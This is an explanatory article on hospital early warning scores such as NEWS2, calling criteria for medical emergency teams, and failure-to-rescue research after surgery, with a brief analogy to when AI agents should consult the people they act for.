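# Early warning scores and mandatory calls to seniors in hospitals, and what they teach about when AI agents should consult people

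## How does a hospital ward decide when a senior must be called?

Hospital staff give a patient points for how far each vital sign, such as pulse or blood pressure, is from normal, and the total is the patient's early warning score. When the score reaches a set value, the trigger threshold, the nurse or junior doctor at the bedside must call someone with more authority or skill, a step known as escalation. Many hospitals, especially in Australia, instead use calling criteria, a list of signs or events, any one of which requires a call. Both kinds of rule are meant for general wards, where most inpatients stay and staff don't watch any patient continuously.

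Hospitals introduced mandatory calls to seniors because patients who collapse on a ward have often been getting worse for hours, with the evidence already on their charts. Hillman's *Rapid response systems* (2008), drawing on studies from 1990 and 1994, reports that serious abnormalities in vital signs precede over 80% of cardiac arrests in hospital, within the eight hours before the arrest. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025) gives a lower figure for deterioration in general, with abnormal vital signs in 59% of cases. A score based on vital signs could therefore catch most deteriorating patients, but it would miss about four in ten.

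Hillman also complained that the hospital hierarchy delayed treatment. Nurses had always recorded the signs and noticed which patients were "going off", but they had neither the training nor the authority to act. They relied on junior doctors who had learnt little advanced resuscitation themselves, and the specialist in charge could not always be reached. A problem passed up through the levels of seniority could take hours or even days to reach someone able to treat it. With a written threshold, a nurse no longer has to justify the call by her own opinion.

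### From the measurement to the treatment

On an ordinary British ward, one nurse often looks after six to ten patients. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues note that the most stable of these have their vital signs taken less often than every four hours. Patients who need continuous oxygen have theirs taken at least every four hours. In a high dependency unit, one step up, a nurse usually has two patients and checks them hourly, and in intensive care each patient usually has their own nurse. The problem is that a patient can become ill enough to need closer watching while still in a bed where the next check may be hours away. *Circadian pattern of activation of the medical emergency team* reports that nurses at one Australian hospital made routine observations at 02:00, 06:00, 10:00, 14:00, 18:00 and 22:00. A patient there who starts to bleed internally at 22:15 is not due for another routine check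 until 02:00.

For an early warning score to help a patient, five things must happen. Someone must measure the patient's vital signs properly, which for breathing means counting breaths against a clock. Someone, or the ward's software, must recognise that the readings have crossed a threshold. A nurse must then make the call, and a person with the right skills must come. That person must find out what is wrong and treat it, or move the patient somewhere that can. Specialists call the first three steps the afferent limb of the system, after the nerves that carry signals inwards, and the last two the efferent limb. A failure in either limb can leave the patient without help, for example if nobody counts their breaths or if the only doctor on duty is busy in an operating theatre.

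Some hospitals have a rapid response team, made up of staff with critical care skills who go to a ward before a patient goes into cardiac arrest. Australians call it a medical emergency team, and in Britain a critical care outreach team often does the job. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes one hospital where any member of the clinical staff, including physiotherapists, social workers and speech therapists, could call the team by dialling 7777. An intensive care doctor, an intensive care nurse and a doctor from the receiving medical unit then came to the bedside. Before the hospital set up this team, it had only a cardiac arrest team.

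### The points in NEWS2

The best-known score is the UK's National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which the Royal College of Physicians launched in 2012 and revised as NEWS2 in *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Staff score each of six signs from 0 to 3 and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, so the total runs from 0 to 20. The table rearranges the College's *Chart 1* (2017) by number of points. Where a cell has two ranges, a reading in either earns those points.

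| Sign | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less |
| Air or extra oxygen | air | | oxygen | |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
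| Consciousness | alert | | | anything less |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

Oxygen saturation is the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen, which a clip on the finger can estimate. A second scale replaces this row for some patients with chronic lung disease. Systolic pressure is the peak pressure as the heart contracts. "Anything less" than alert covers a patient who responds only to a voice, only to pain or not at all, and since 2017 it has also covered new confusion. The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to assume that confusion is new if they cannot tell.

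The score doesn't rise evenly as a patient's measurements worsen. Twenty breaths a minute score 0, but twenty-one score 2. Low blood pressure starts to score at 110, while high blood pressure scores nothing until it reaches 220. Oxygen is scored only by whether the patient is receiving it, so a patient whose supply goes up from 2 litres a minute to 10 still scores 2. This became a problem with COVID-19, which could increase a patient's need for oxygen very fast. On its web page *The National Early Warning Score*, the Royal College of Physicians tells staff to call a competent decision maker about any increase in oxygen for those patients.

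The Royal College of Physicians excludes children under 16 and pregnant women from NEWS2, because their bodies respond differently to acute illness. It also advises caution after spinal cord injury, which can itself disturb the pulse and blood pressure. The College's *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* (2020) covers missing readings. If the ward lacks the equipment for a reading, staff add up the scores they have and mark the total incomplete. If they have the equipment but still cannot get a reading, they should treat that as a reason for an immediate response.

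### What each score requires

A total score is useful only once someone ties it to an action. The tiers below take their monitoring and responses from the Royal College of Physicians' *Chart 4* (2017) and their risk labels from the College's *Chart 2* (2017).

| NEWS2 | Risk | Minimum monitoring | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Carry on with routine monitoring |
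| 1–4 in total | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to monitor more often or escalate |
| 3 in any one sign | Low to medium | Hourly | The nurse informs the patient's medical team, who review and decide whether to escalate |
| 5–6 in total | Medium | Hourly | The nurse informs the medical team immediately and asks for urgent assessment by a clinician or team competent in acute illness |
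| 7 or more in total | High | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs the medical team, at specialist registrar level or above; a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment and considers a move to high dependency or intensive care |

Under the chart, staff should inform a registered nurse when a patient's score is in the lowest tier above zero. On many wards a healthcare assistant takes the readings, so the first step of escalation can be from an assistant to a nurse, with no doctor involved.

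Who counts as a senior depends on the score. At 5 or 6 it is usually a ward doctor or a nurse from an acute care team, whose main task is to decide whether the patient needs staff with critical care skills. At 7 the chart specifies a specialist registrar, a doctor well into specialist training but below a consultant. The 2020 guidance is slightly looser. At both levels, the nurse should urgently inform "a clinician competent in the assessment of acutely ill patients", and each hospital decides who that is.

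Under the same guidance, someone should assess a patient with a new score of 5 or 6 within 60 minutes, and a patient with a new score of 7 or more within 30 minutes. If a patient in the higher group does not improve, a senior clinician should review them within 60 minutes. These thresholds apply unless a clinician has already set a different one for that patient. For a score of 7 or more, the guidance also recommends observations every 30 minutes at first, but it repeats the College's earlier statement that continuous monitoring is essential for these patients. A hospital has to reconcile the two in its local policy.

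A patient who had an operation two days ago is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points). Her oxygen saturation is 94% on ordinary air (1), her systolic pressure is 105 (1), her pulse is 95 (1) and her temperature is 38.3°C (1). She is alert (0). None of these readings looks alarming by itself. Plenty of people have a pulse of 95 after walking to the bathroom, and a mild fever is common after surgery. But the total is 6, so the nurse must ask for an urgent review and check her every hour until it happens. The score is meant to catch patients like her, in whom several small changes for the worse may be the early stage of an infection or a bleed.

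Her case also shows how close together the tiers are. If the nurse has to give her oxygen to hold that 94%, her score rises to 8 and she needs an emergency response. If her pulse were 90 instead of 95 and her temperature 38.0°C instead of 38.3°C, she would score 4. She would then need only a nurse's assessment, and her next set of observations might be six hours away. Her true risk is unlikely to change so sharply over such small differences, but any fixed line has this drawback. The College addresses this by treating the score as an aid to clinical judgement, not a replacement for it. Concern about a patient should prompt an urgent review whatever the total, so a nurse who is worried about a patient with a 4 can and should call.

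### Calling criteria

Calling criteria do without the addition. The best-known list comes from the first medical emergency team and served in MERIT, a cluster-randomised trial (one that assigns whole hospitals by chance) in 23 Australian hospitals, which its investigators published in 2005. Hillman, who led the trial, sets the list out as follows. Staff should call the team for:

- a threatened airway;
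- any respiratory arrest, or a respiratory rate below 5 or above 36 a minute;
- any cardiac arrest, a pulse below 40 or above 140, or a systolic pressure below 90;
- a sudden fall in consciousness, by more than 2 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 to 15;
- repeated or prolonged seizures;
- any patient who does not fit the other criteria but about whom they are seriously worried.

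The thresholds on the MERIT list are much further from normal than those that earn a first point in NEWS2, and meeting one of them is enough to call the emergency team. The woman with a score of 6 meets none of them, so on a ward that used only this list, a nurse could call the team only on the grounds of being worried about her. By contrast, a patient with a systolic pressure of 88 and nothing else wrong scores 3 on NEWS2, which brings a review by the ward's own doctors, while the MERIT list brings the emergency team at once. The British scheme escalates in steps and keeps the patient's usual doctors involved, whereas the Australian list has a single step that bypasses them.

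Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams*, report that staff in the hospitals assigned to the new system in MERIT had the short list of criteria attached to their identity badges and saw it on posters throughout the building. Before the system started, there were four months of lectures, videotapes and booklets. Team membership varied between hospitals, but the protocol required the team to be at least equal to the old cardiac arrest team and to include at least one doctor and one nurse from the emergency department or intensive care.

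Other hospitals have changed the thresholds and added criteria. The Australian hospital with the four-hourly rounds set its threshold for fast breathing at more than 30 breaths a minute, and added low oxygen saturation and a urine output below 50 ml over four hours. A hospital in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation* (2025) uses numbers close to MERIT's but gives one point for each abnormal finding and requires a call for any total above zero, so a single abnormal finding is enough, as on a calling list. Some hospitals combine a list with a score. At the hospital in *Outcomes and predictors of in-hospital mortality* (2025), staff call the team for a single abnormal sign, for a total above 6 on an older score known as MEWS, or because one of them is significantly concerned, and they expect the team within five minutes. Its threshold for fast breathing is 28 breaths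 a minute.

The cut-off for breathing rate therefore ranges from 28 to 36 breaths a minute across these lists, while NEWS2 gives its maximum of 3 points at 25 or more. This range suggests that local preference has had a lot of influence on where hospitals set the cut-off. Every list includes worry, and NEWS2 has a similar rule that concern overrides the score. Researchers have also studied how much a nurse's worry adds to the numbers.

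### Where the rules came from, and whether they have changed

Liverpool Hospital in Sydney set up the first medical emergency team in 1989. It renamed its cardiac arrest team and gave staff a list of abnormal signs that justified a call before a patient's heart stopped. Britain began with a points system instead. In 1997 Morgan and colleagues published an early warning score that nurses could add up at the bedside from a few routine observations. Hospitals adopted the score but changed it in different ways, so a nurse who moved to another hospital, or sometimes just another ward, might find that the same observations gave a different score.

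The use of many different scores, more than any gap in the science, led to the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). In 2007 a Royal College of Physicians task force said there was no justification for using so many. The group that then designed a national score had a review of 33 existing systems, but judged the evidence "very limited and far from optimal". Its members wanted a trigger sensitive enough to bring responders when they were needed, but not so sensitive that needless alerts wore them out. Bryan Williams, who chaired the group, later recalled that building the score was relatively straightforward, but convincing the proponents of all the existing scores to give up their own was hard.

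The points NEWS assigns to vital signs are based on data. NEWS is a slightly altered version of ViEWS, a score that Prytherch and colleagues derived in 2011 from 198,755 sets of vital signs in 35,585 acute medical patients. According to the College, NEWS predicted serious deterioration as well as the best existing scores and better than most. The evidence for the required responses is weaker, because the College took them from expert opinion. No comparable dataset showed that staff should call a ward doctor at a score of 5 and a critical care team at 7, or that an hour was the right interval between checks.

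The 2017 revision, NEWS2, did not change the thresholds. It added new confusion to the signs that are scored, introduced the second oxygen scale, redesigned the chart and put more emphasis on a score of 5 as the point at which to suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had adopted the original without a central order. NHS England has since made NEWS2 compulsory in acute hospitals and ambulances, according to the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (2026).

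Hospital charts still use the numbers from the 2017 NEWS2 report. The report set a review date of 2022, but there has been no NEWS3, and the College's web page still presents NEWS2 as the latest version. In April 2026 SIGN, Scotland's guideline body, searched the recent literature to see whether its guideline on deteriorating patients needed updating. Its *3-year scoping report* (2026) records "no change in recommendations" against every study of early warning scores it found. The chair did favour a review of the guideline, chiefly to add maternity care and a way for families to call for help. A larger change may come from a research project in Newcastle. Its protocol, *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2* (2025), proposes adding more patient information to the vital signs, with trials in working hospitals from 2026 and use across the UK by 2029.

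People who build and use AI agents also have to decide when an agent should consult a person. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions with limited supervision, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An agent working on a company's accounts, for example, will reach points where it can either continue or stop and ask its principal. If it asks too rarely, a mistake may continue unnoticed, and if it asks too often, the principal may stop reading the questions. Hospital staff have had written rules for a similar choice since 1989, and researchers have counted both the calls that staff failed to make and the unnecessary calls they made.

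## How much does the response to a complication matter?

An early call to a senior can save a patient only if survival depends on what staff do once something has gone wrong. Most of the evidence that it does comes from surgery, where researchers can count how many patients had a complication, such as pneumonia, a bleed or a blood clot, and how many of those patients died. They call such a death a failure to rescue if staff might have been able to treat the complication. The failure-to-rescue rate is the share of patients with a complication who die. If 200 patients have complications and 30 of them die, the rate is 15%, however many others had the same operation without a complication.

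Silber and colleagues introduced the measure in 1992 in a study of 5,972 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, who had a planned operation on the gallbladder or prostate. Complications depended mainly on the patient, while death after a complication depended more on the hospital and less on how ill the patient had been on admission. This was a difference of degree, although the review *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* describes these deaths as linked to the hospital and not the patient.

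The reasoning behind the measure is that a frail man with bad lungs is more likely than most to get pneumonia wherever he has his operation, but once he has it, his survival depends partly on how soon someone notices and what they do next. The National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses measures of care, argued that the measure is also less sensitive than plain mortality to mistakes in adjusting for how ill patients are, since every patient it covers already has a complication.

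### Similar complication rates, different death rates

The best-known study is *Variation in hospital mortality associated with inpatient surgery*, by Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009). They studied 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery in American hospitals from 2005 to 2007, ranked the hospitals by risk-adjusted death rate and divided them into five groups. In the group with the lowest mortality, 3.5% of patients died, compared with 6.9% in the group with the highest.

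Complication rates were similar in the hospitals with the highest and lowest mortality. In the highest-mortality hospitals, 24.6% of patients had a complication of some kind, against 26.9% in the lowest-mortality hospitals. Major complications were slightly more common in the highest-mortality hospitals, at 18.2% against 16.2%. The large difference was in deaths among patients who had a major complication, at 21.4% in the highest-mortality hospitals and 12.5% in the lowest. NEJM Clinician adds that the two groups did similar mixes of operations, so harder surgery is not an obvious explanation.

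The share of surgical patients who die after a major complication equals the complication rate times the failure-to-rescue rate. Suppose a quarter of surgical patients at each of two hospitals have a major complication. If the first hospital's failure-to-rescue rate is 12.5%, about 3.1% of its surgical patients die after a complication. If the second hospital's rate is 21.4%, about 5.4% do, a death rate about 70% higher with the same complication rate.

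The actual rates of major complications were lower than a quarter, and with those rates, deaths after a major complication come to 2.0% of patients at the lowest-mortality hospitals and 3.9% at the highest. If the highest-mortality hospitals had kept their own complication rate but rescued patients as well as the best did, their 3.9% would have fallen to 2.3%. If they had matched only the complication rate, it would have fallen to 3.5%. Survival after a complication therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the gap between 2.0% and 3.9%, though this is an estimate because adjusted rates don't multiply exactly. Total mortality was 3.5% and 6.9%, so about 1.5% and 3% of patients died without a recorded major complication. The failure-to-rescue rate does not include these deaths, which were also about twice as common at the worst hospitals as at the best.

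Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick (2009), in *Complications, Failure to Rescue, and Mortality With Major Inpatient Surgery*, found a wider gap among Medicare patients who had one of six major operations on the heart, aorta, pancreas or oesophagus. Mortality was 3.0% in the best fifth of hospitals and 8.0% in the worst. Other researchers later followed 83,747 patients at 90 hospitals who had coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked heart artery. They divided the hospitals into thirds by comparing actual deaths with expected ones. Predicted risk was much the same in each third, but mortality was 1.4% in the best and 2.8% in the worst. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

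| Patients | Hospitals | Complication rate | Deaths among those patients | Deaths after a complication, share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and vascular surgery, major complications | Best fifth | 16.2% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| | Worst fifth | 18.2% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Six major operations, Medicare | Best fifth | 32.7% | 6.8% | 2.2% |
| | Worst fifth | 36.4% | 16.7% | 6.1% |
| Coronary bypass, five major complications | Best third | 11.1% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
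| | Worst third | 12.2% | 14.3% | 1.7% |

Ranking hospitals by deaths probably exaggerates the contrast, because the same deaths count towards both a hospital's rank and its failure-to-rescue rate. A run of bad luck moves a hospital towards the worst group and raises its failure-to-rescue rate, but hardly changes its complication rate. The pattern still appears when hospitals are sorted by something other than deaths, so the ranking doesn't fully explain it. *Hospital Volume and Failure to Rescue With High-risk Surgery* (Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick, 2011) sorted them by how many operations they did each year, counting three types of major cancer surgery. Among 37,865 Medicare patients, the complication rate was 42.7% in the fifth of hospitals with the fewest operations and 38.9% in the fifth with the most. Among patients who had a complication, 30.3% died in the low-volume hospitals and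 13.1% in the high-volume ones.

Hospitals also differ in how often patients die after complications outside planned surgery. *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality* reports that 13.6% of injured patients with complications at high-mortality hospitals died, compared with 7.4% at low-mortality ones, even though patients at the high-mortality hospitals had a slightly lower expected mortality.

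But complication rates sometimes differ more between hospitals. *Failure to Rescue Rates After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (Edwards, Ferraris and colleagues, 2016) used records of 604,154 bypass patients at 1,105 centres. Complications rose from 11.4% in the third of centres with the lowest mortality to 15.7% in the third with the highest, while the failure-to-rescue rate more than doubled. Preventing complications at the high-mortality centres would also have saved lives.

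### The Swiss figures

*Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) measured the variation across Switzerland. Of 2.4 million surgical patients between 2019 and 2023, 41,506 had at least one of five serious complications, and 7,310 of those (17.6%) died in hospital. The researchers compared the 61 hospitals that had at least 100 patients with these complications, adjusting for age, other illnesses, type of complication and type of surgery.

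The odds of death were 3.1 times as high at the worst hospital as at the best. A patient with an 18% risk of death at an average hospital would face about 11% at the best and 28% at the worst. But most hospitals were near the middle. In the main analysis, 42 of the 61 performed as expected, five better and 14 worse.

Only 3.4% of the variation in who died came from differences between hospitals. The rest came from differences between patients or from things the researchers couldn't measure. The 3.4% describes how well the hospital predicts whether one patient dies, and even a small effect adds up across 39,360 patients. Schwappach and colleagues estimated that there were 1,045 more deaths over five years than average performance would have produced, or 14.7% of all deaths in the sample. Two hospitals accounted for 39% of the excess.

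The figure of about one death in seven is probably a better guide to the scale of the problem than the near-doubling between the best and worst American groups, because it covers good and bad hospitals together. It is still uncertain, since some of the excess may reflect patients who were sicker than the data showed. But the comparison is with an average hospital, and average hospitals could presumably improve too.

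### Nurses, intensive care and experience

Schwappach and colleagues cite British research in which hospitals with more clinically qualified staff per bed had lower failure-to-rescue rates, and American research that found better survival in larger hospitals and those with more intensive care capacity. Nurse staffing is a plausible cause, because a nurse with fewer patients has more time to take observations properly and to chase a doctor who hasn't come. But hospitals that employ more nurses often also have better equipment and more specialists, so it's hard to separate these effects by comparing hospitals.

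Evidence from the American cancer operations indicates that experience matters. Teams at the hospitals with the fewest operations averaged fewer than two a year of each kind. The review *Volume-Outcome Relationship in Surgical and Cardiac Transcatheter Interventions* reports a similar result for almost 120,000 Medicare patients who had heart or aortic surgery. Volume was more closely related to failure to rescue than to complications in these patients.

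Ghaferi and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hollenbeck on complex urological surgery, in which differences in capacity, staffing and specialist services explained nearly 60% of the link between a hospital's volume and its mortality. That link is only part of why hospitals differ. Ghaferi and colleagues point out that these hospital features are stand-ins for good care. For example, you can't tell from the number of intensive care beds whether ward staff ask for one in time.

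In other studies, the benefit of higher volume disappears or reverses. In Switzerland, the risk of death was higher at hospitals that did more surgery. These hospitals also received more transferred patients, who were sicker, but excluding those patients hardly changed the hospitals' ranking. In New South Wales, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Trends and Variations in the Rates of Hospital Complications*, found lower failure-to-rescue rates in smaller hospitals than in the big referral hospitals. For bowel surgery, *Enhanced Recovery Independently Lowers Failure to Rescue After Colorectal Surgery* (2025) lists studies with conflicting results on both volume and teaching status.

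In the Dutch study *Hospital Teaching Status and Patients' Outcomes After Colon Cancer Surgery*, teaching hospitals had lower failure-to-rescue rates than general hospitals after the researchers adjusted for volume. But rates also varied within each type. Nine hospitals did significantly better than the national average of 12.2% and three did significantly worse, and both groups included teaching and general hospitals.

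*Impact of Residents' Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* (2026) came closer to testing staffing, because it compared the same service with and without its junior doctors, who had resigned en masse. Thirty-day mortality did not rise, and a simple comparison found no significant change in failure to rescue. After adjustment for other factors, the junior doctors' absence did predict failure to rescue. A result that appears only after adjustment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with these doctors catching some problems early.

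### Recording and case mix

A hospital can lower its failure-to-rescue rate without changing its care by recording more of the milder complications. Suppose that 200 patients have complications and 25 of them die. The rate is 12.5% if staff record all 200 cases, but if they leave out milder ones and record only 120, the same 25 deaths give a rate of 20.8%. That difference is almost as large as the one between the best and worst groups in the study of 84,730 patients.

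Uneven reporting may have distorted the cancer study, which used the claims that hospitals submit for payment. The hospitals with the fewest operations reported surgical wound infections in 6.7% of patients, and 28.9% of those infected patients died. The busiest hospitals reported infections in 8.9% of patients, and 8.6% of those infected died. The hospitals with the fewest operations may have been very bad at treating infections, or they may have reported only the serious ones. The study of 84,730 patients is less open to this objection because it used clinical data that hospitals collected to measure surgical outcomes. In Switzerland, reviewers who checked 100 flagged cases against the medical notes confirmed 82. In two-thirds of the false positives, the patient already had the complication on admission.

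The kind of complication matters as much as the number. About 5% of the Swiss patients with a blood clot died, compared with 29% of those with shock or cardiac arrest, so a hospital whose complications are mostly clots will look good at rescue. In the cancer study, lung failure was twice as common at the hospitals with the fewest operations. That explains only some of their higher overall death rate, because 47.0% of their patients with lung failure died, compared with 22.1% at the busiest hospitals.

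Shock and cardiac arrest can themselves result from a slow response. A patient who is bleeding internally may go into shock because nobody responded in time, and the Swiss measure then counts the shock as a complication. The poor response has raised the complication rate, so that rate is not really independent of the failure-to-rescue rate it is multiplied by. A hospital's failure-to-rescue rate might even rise as it got better at preventing shock, if the patients who still went into shock were the hardest to save.

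The review *The Emerging Role of "Failure to Rescue" as the Primary Quality Metric* (2023) found that researchers also disagree about which complications to count. In the bypass study, the failure-to-rescue rate in the worst third of hospitals was 14.3% with a list of five major complications and 6.8% with a list of 19. Patients' expected risk accounted for 14% of the variation between hospitals with the short list and 51% with the long one.

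The failure-to-rescue rate is the share of patients with a recorded complication who die, so it leaves out deaths with no recorded complication. *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation*, an English audit of emergency surgery, reports 1,029 deaths in hospital, 172 of them with no recorded complication. The published rate was 24.3%. It would have been 27.8% if all 172 of those patients had had a complication that nobody recorded.

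### How much of the gap could a calling rule close?

Even a perfectly recorded failure-to-rescue rate would reflect all five steps from measuring the vital signs to treating the patient. A calling rule mainly affects the call, though a score also helps staff recognise that they need to make one. The rule can do little for a patient whose doctor arrives quickly but makes the wrong diagnosis, or for one who needs an intensive care bed when none is free.

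Of every 100 patients with major complications at the highest-mortality American hospitals, about 21 die. Probably 12 or 13 of those would have died at the best hospitals too, which leaves about nine deaths that better care might prevent. If late or missing calls caused a third of those nine, a perfect calling rule would save three of the 100 patients, or about five in every 1,000 who have surgery there. The one-third share is only an assumption, and none of these comparisons between hospitals gives the true figure.

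Studies of individual cases confirm that delays in recognition and calling occur. Helling, Martin and Martin (2014), in *Failure events in transition of care for surgical patients*, examined unplanned moves to intensive care after surgery and found that failure to detect how ill patients were contributed to delays in escalation. Such a study can identify where the process broke down, but it can't show how many patients would have lived if someone had called earlier. To find that out, researchers have to change the calling rule in some hospitals and compare deaths there with deaths in hospitals that haven't changed it.

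## Should one very abnormal sign trigger the call, or a total score?

A hospital can base its calling rule on a list of calling criteria or on an early warning score. Calling criteria treat each sign separately, so small changes in several signs never trigger a call. An early warning score adds small changes together, but it caps each sign's contribution, at 3 points in NEWS2.

The woman who scored 6 two days after her operation was within every limit on the MERIT list. A man breathing 38 times a minute, with all his other signs normal, would be over the list's limit of 36, so the nurse would have to call the emergency team at once. Under NEWS2 he would score 3, the same as at 25 breaths a minute, and the nurse would inform the ward's own doctors and check him every hour. The emergency response starts at 7, so he would need four more points, for example from going onto oxygen (2) and having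 a pulse of 115 (2). The nurse could still call the team if she were worried about him, but his score would not require it.

It isn't obvious which of the two is in more danger. The man may be in pain or having a panic attack, or he may have a blood clot in his lungs. Researchers have tried to settle the general question by using large databases of vital signs to check what happened to patients in the 24 hours after each set of readings.

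### How the points were set

The points in NEWS come almost unchanged from ViEWS. In *ViEWS*, Prytherch, Smith and colleagues drafted a score that nurses could use on paper, based on what doctors already knew about vital signs and an analysis of published scores. They then adjusted the cut-offs between bands by trial and error to make the score predict death in hospital within 24 hours as well as possible. They used 198,755 sets of readings, which staff at a medical assessment unit in Portsmouth had entered on handheld devices between 2006 and 2008. The patient died within 24 hours of about 1% of the sets.

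That database contained few extreme readings, so it was a poor guide to how many points to give a breathing rate of 38. When the Royal College of Physicians turned ViEWS into NEWS, its working group relied on professional opinion when it recommended 3 points for extreme values. The man's 3 points therefore rest on less evidence than the 1s and 2s that make up the woman's 6.

Researchers usually judge a score by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve. At any trigger threshold, the score has a sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) and a specificity (the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged). Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a random set of readings from a patient who later deteriorated scores higher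 than a random set from one who did not, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

*The ability of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) to discriminate patients* (Smith, Prytherch and colleagues, 2013) compared how well NEWS and 33 other scores predicted death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours. NEWS had an area under the ROC curve of 0.873. This means that if one patient's observations were followed by such an event and another's were not, NEWS would rank the first as higher risk about 87 times out of 100. The areas for the other scores ranged from 0.736 to 0.834. To detect about 75% of the events, staff would have to respond to about 17% of all NEWS values, compared with about 22% for the best of the other scores.

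But the team had used the same database to tune ViEWS, which favoured NEWS. NEWS's lead was smallest for cardiac arrest alone, where it scored 0.722 and the best alternative 0.710, a difference within the margin of error. Smith and colleagues suggest that some arrests happen suddenly, with no earlier change in vital signs.

NEWS has also done well elsewhere, though sometimes with lower figures. *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients With and Without* compared systems in patients in California and Illinois, including Between the Flags, the calling criteria of New South Wales. Among patients with suspected infection, NEWS had the largest area in both states. Among patients without suspected infection, every system was poor at predicting death or a move to intensive care, and NEWS had an area of only 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois.

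### NEWS against 44 sets of calling criteria

A list of calling criteria has no threshold to adjust, so it has one sensitivity and one specificity instead of a curve. Smith, Prytherch and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of the Ability of the Physiologic Components of Medical Emergency*, plotted 44 such lists as single points on the same graph as the NEWS curve. They used 2.2 million sets of readings from 103,998 hospital stays in Portsmouth between 2011 and 2013. They left out the criteria for worry, threatened airways and seizures, because staff who use NEWS should call for those too.

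The table shows some of the results for death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours. One of these events followed 0.9% of sets, and the last column is calculated from that rate and the other two columns.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all sets that trigger a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 7 or more | 44.5% | 97.4% | 3.0% |
| Original list in a study by MERIT investigators | 31.4% | 96.4% | 3.9% |
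| NEWS of 6 or more | 56.0% | 95.2% | 5.3% |
| Bellomo's list (breathing below 8 or above 30) | 42.4% | 95.3% | 5.0% |
| NEWS of 5 or more | 66.8% | 91.4% | 9.1% |
| NEWS of 3 or more | 85.2% | 73.8% | 26.7% |
| Harrison's "early" list (milder limits) | 71.2% | 71.5% | 28.9% |

The NEWS curve was above all 44 points. For example, Bellomo's list and a NEWS of 6 would produce almost the same number of calls, but the list would flag 42% of the sets that preceded an event, compared with 56% for NEWS. Some lists were more sensitive than a NEWS of 7, but only because they led to more calls. Smith and colleagues also argue that a hospital can move the NEWS threshold to suit its staffing, whereas a list either triggers a call or doesn't. This argument is weaker than the numerical evidence, because a hospital can add a second list of milder signs for calling a ward doctor, as New South Wales has done.

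The team had a stake in the result, because Smith had sat on the group that designed NEWS and the hospital earned royalties from the software that recorded the readings. But pooled figures from other hospitals are close to theirs. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, report that a threshold of 7 flags 4% of observations and detects 56% of deaths within 24 hours, compared with 54% in Portsmouth. A threshold of 5 flags 9% and detects 73%, compared with 75% in Portsmouth.

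The 44.5% sensitivity is a share of sets of readings, so it doesn't mean that the hospital would miss more than half of its deteriorating patients. A patient may have six or more sets taken in the day before an event. If five score below 7 and the last scores 8, the nurse still calls, though perhaps later than she should have. In American data discussed below, a NEWS threshold of 7 flagged 31.5% of the sets that preceded an event but 67.3% of the hospital stays that included one.

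A harder problem is that all these studies judge a score by how well it predicts deaths, when its purpose is to prevent them. Holland and Kellett compare NEWS to a fire alarm, which nobody would judge by how accurately it predicted which buildings would burn down. The studies count a call as a false alarm if it leads to treatment that saves the patient, and as a success if the patient was beyond help. This affects lists and totals alike, so it probably doesn't change which does better, but it makes the exact percentages less meaningful.

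### What a single score of 3 adds

NEWS also requires a call to the ward's doctors when any one sign scores 3 points, even if the total is below 5. *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high* (Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, 2014) tested this rule on sets of readings with totals of 3, 4 and 5, comparing the risk of a serious event when the total did and did not include a single 3. The total mattered more than whether it included a 3. Holland and Kellett's explanation is that one badly abnormal sign often has a simple cause. A very fast pulse, for instance, may come from pain or anxiety, which are easy to treat.

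*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* measures the extra work created by a single-sign trigger, using a score for frail older patients. On a 24-bed ward, alerting staff when any one sign scored 3, as well as when the total reached 5, produced about 1.5 more alerts a day and detected about one more event every ten days. Staff would therefore answer about 14 extra alerts, 13 of them false, for each extra event detected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who answers. Fourteen short visits from a ward doctor over ten days may be reasonable for an earlier warning, but sending an intensive care team each time would be hard to justify.

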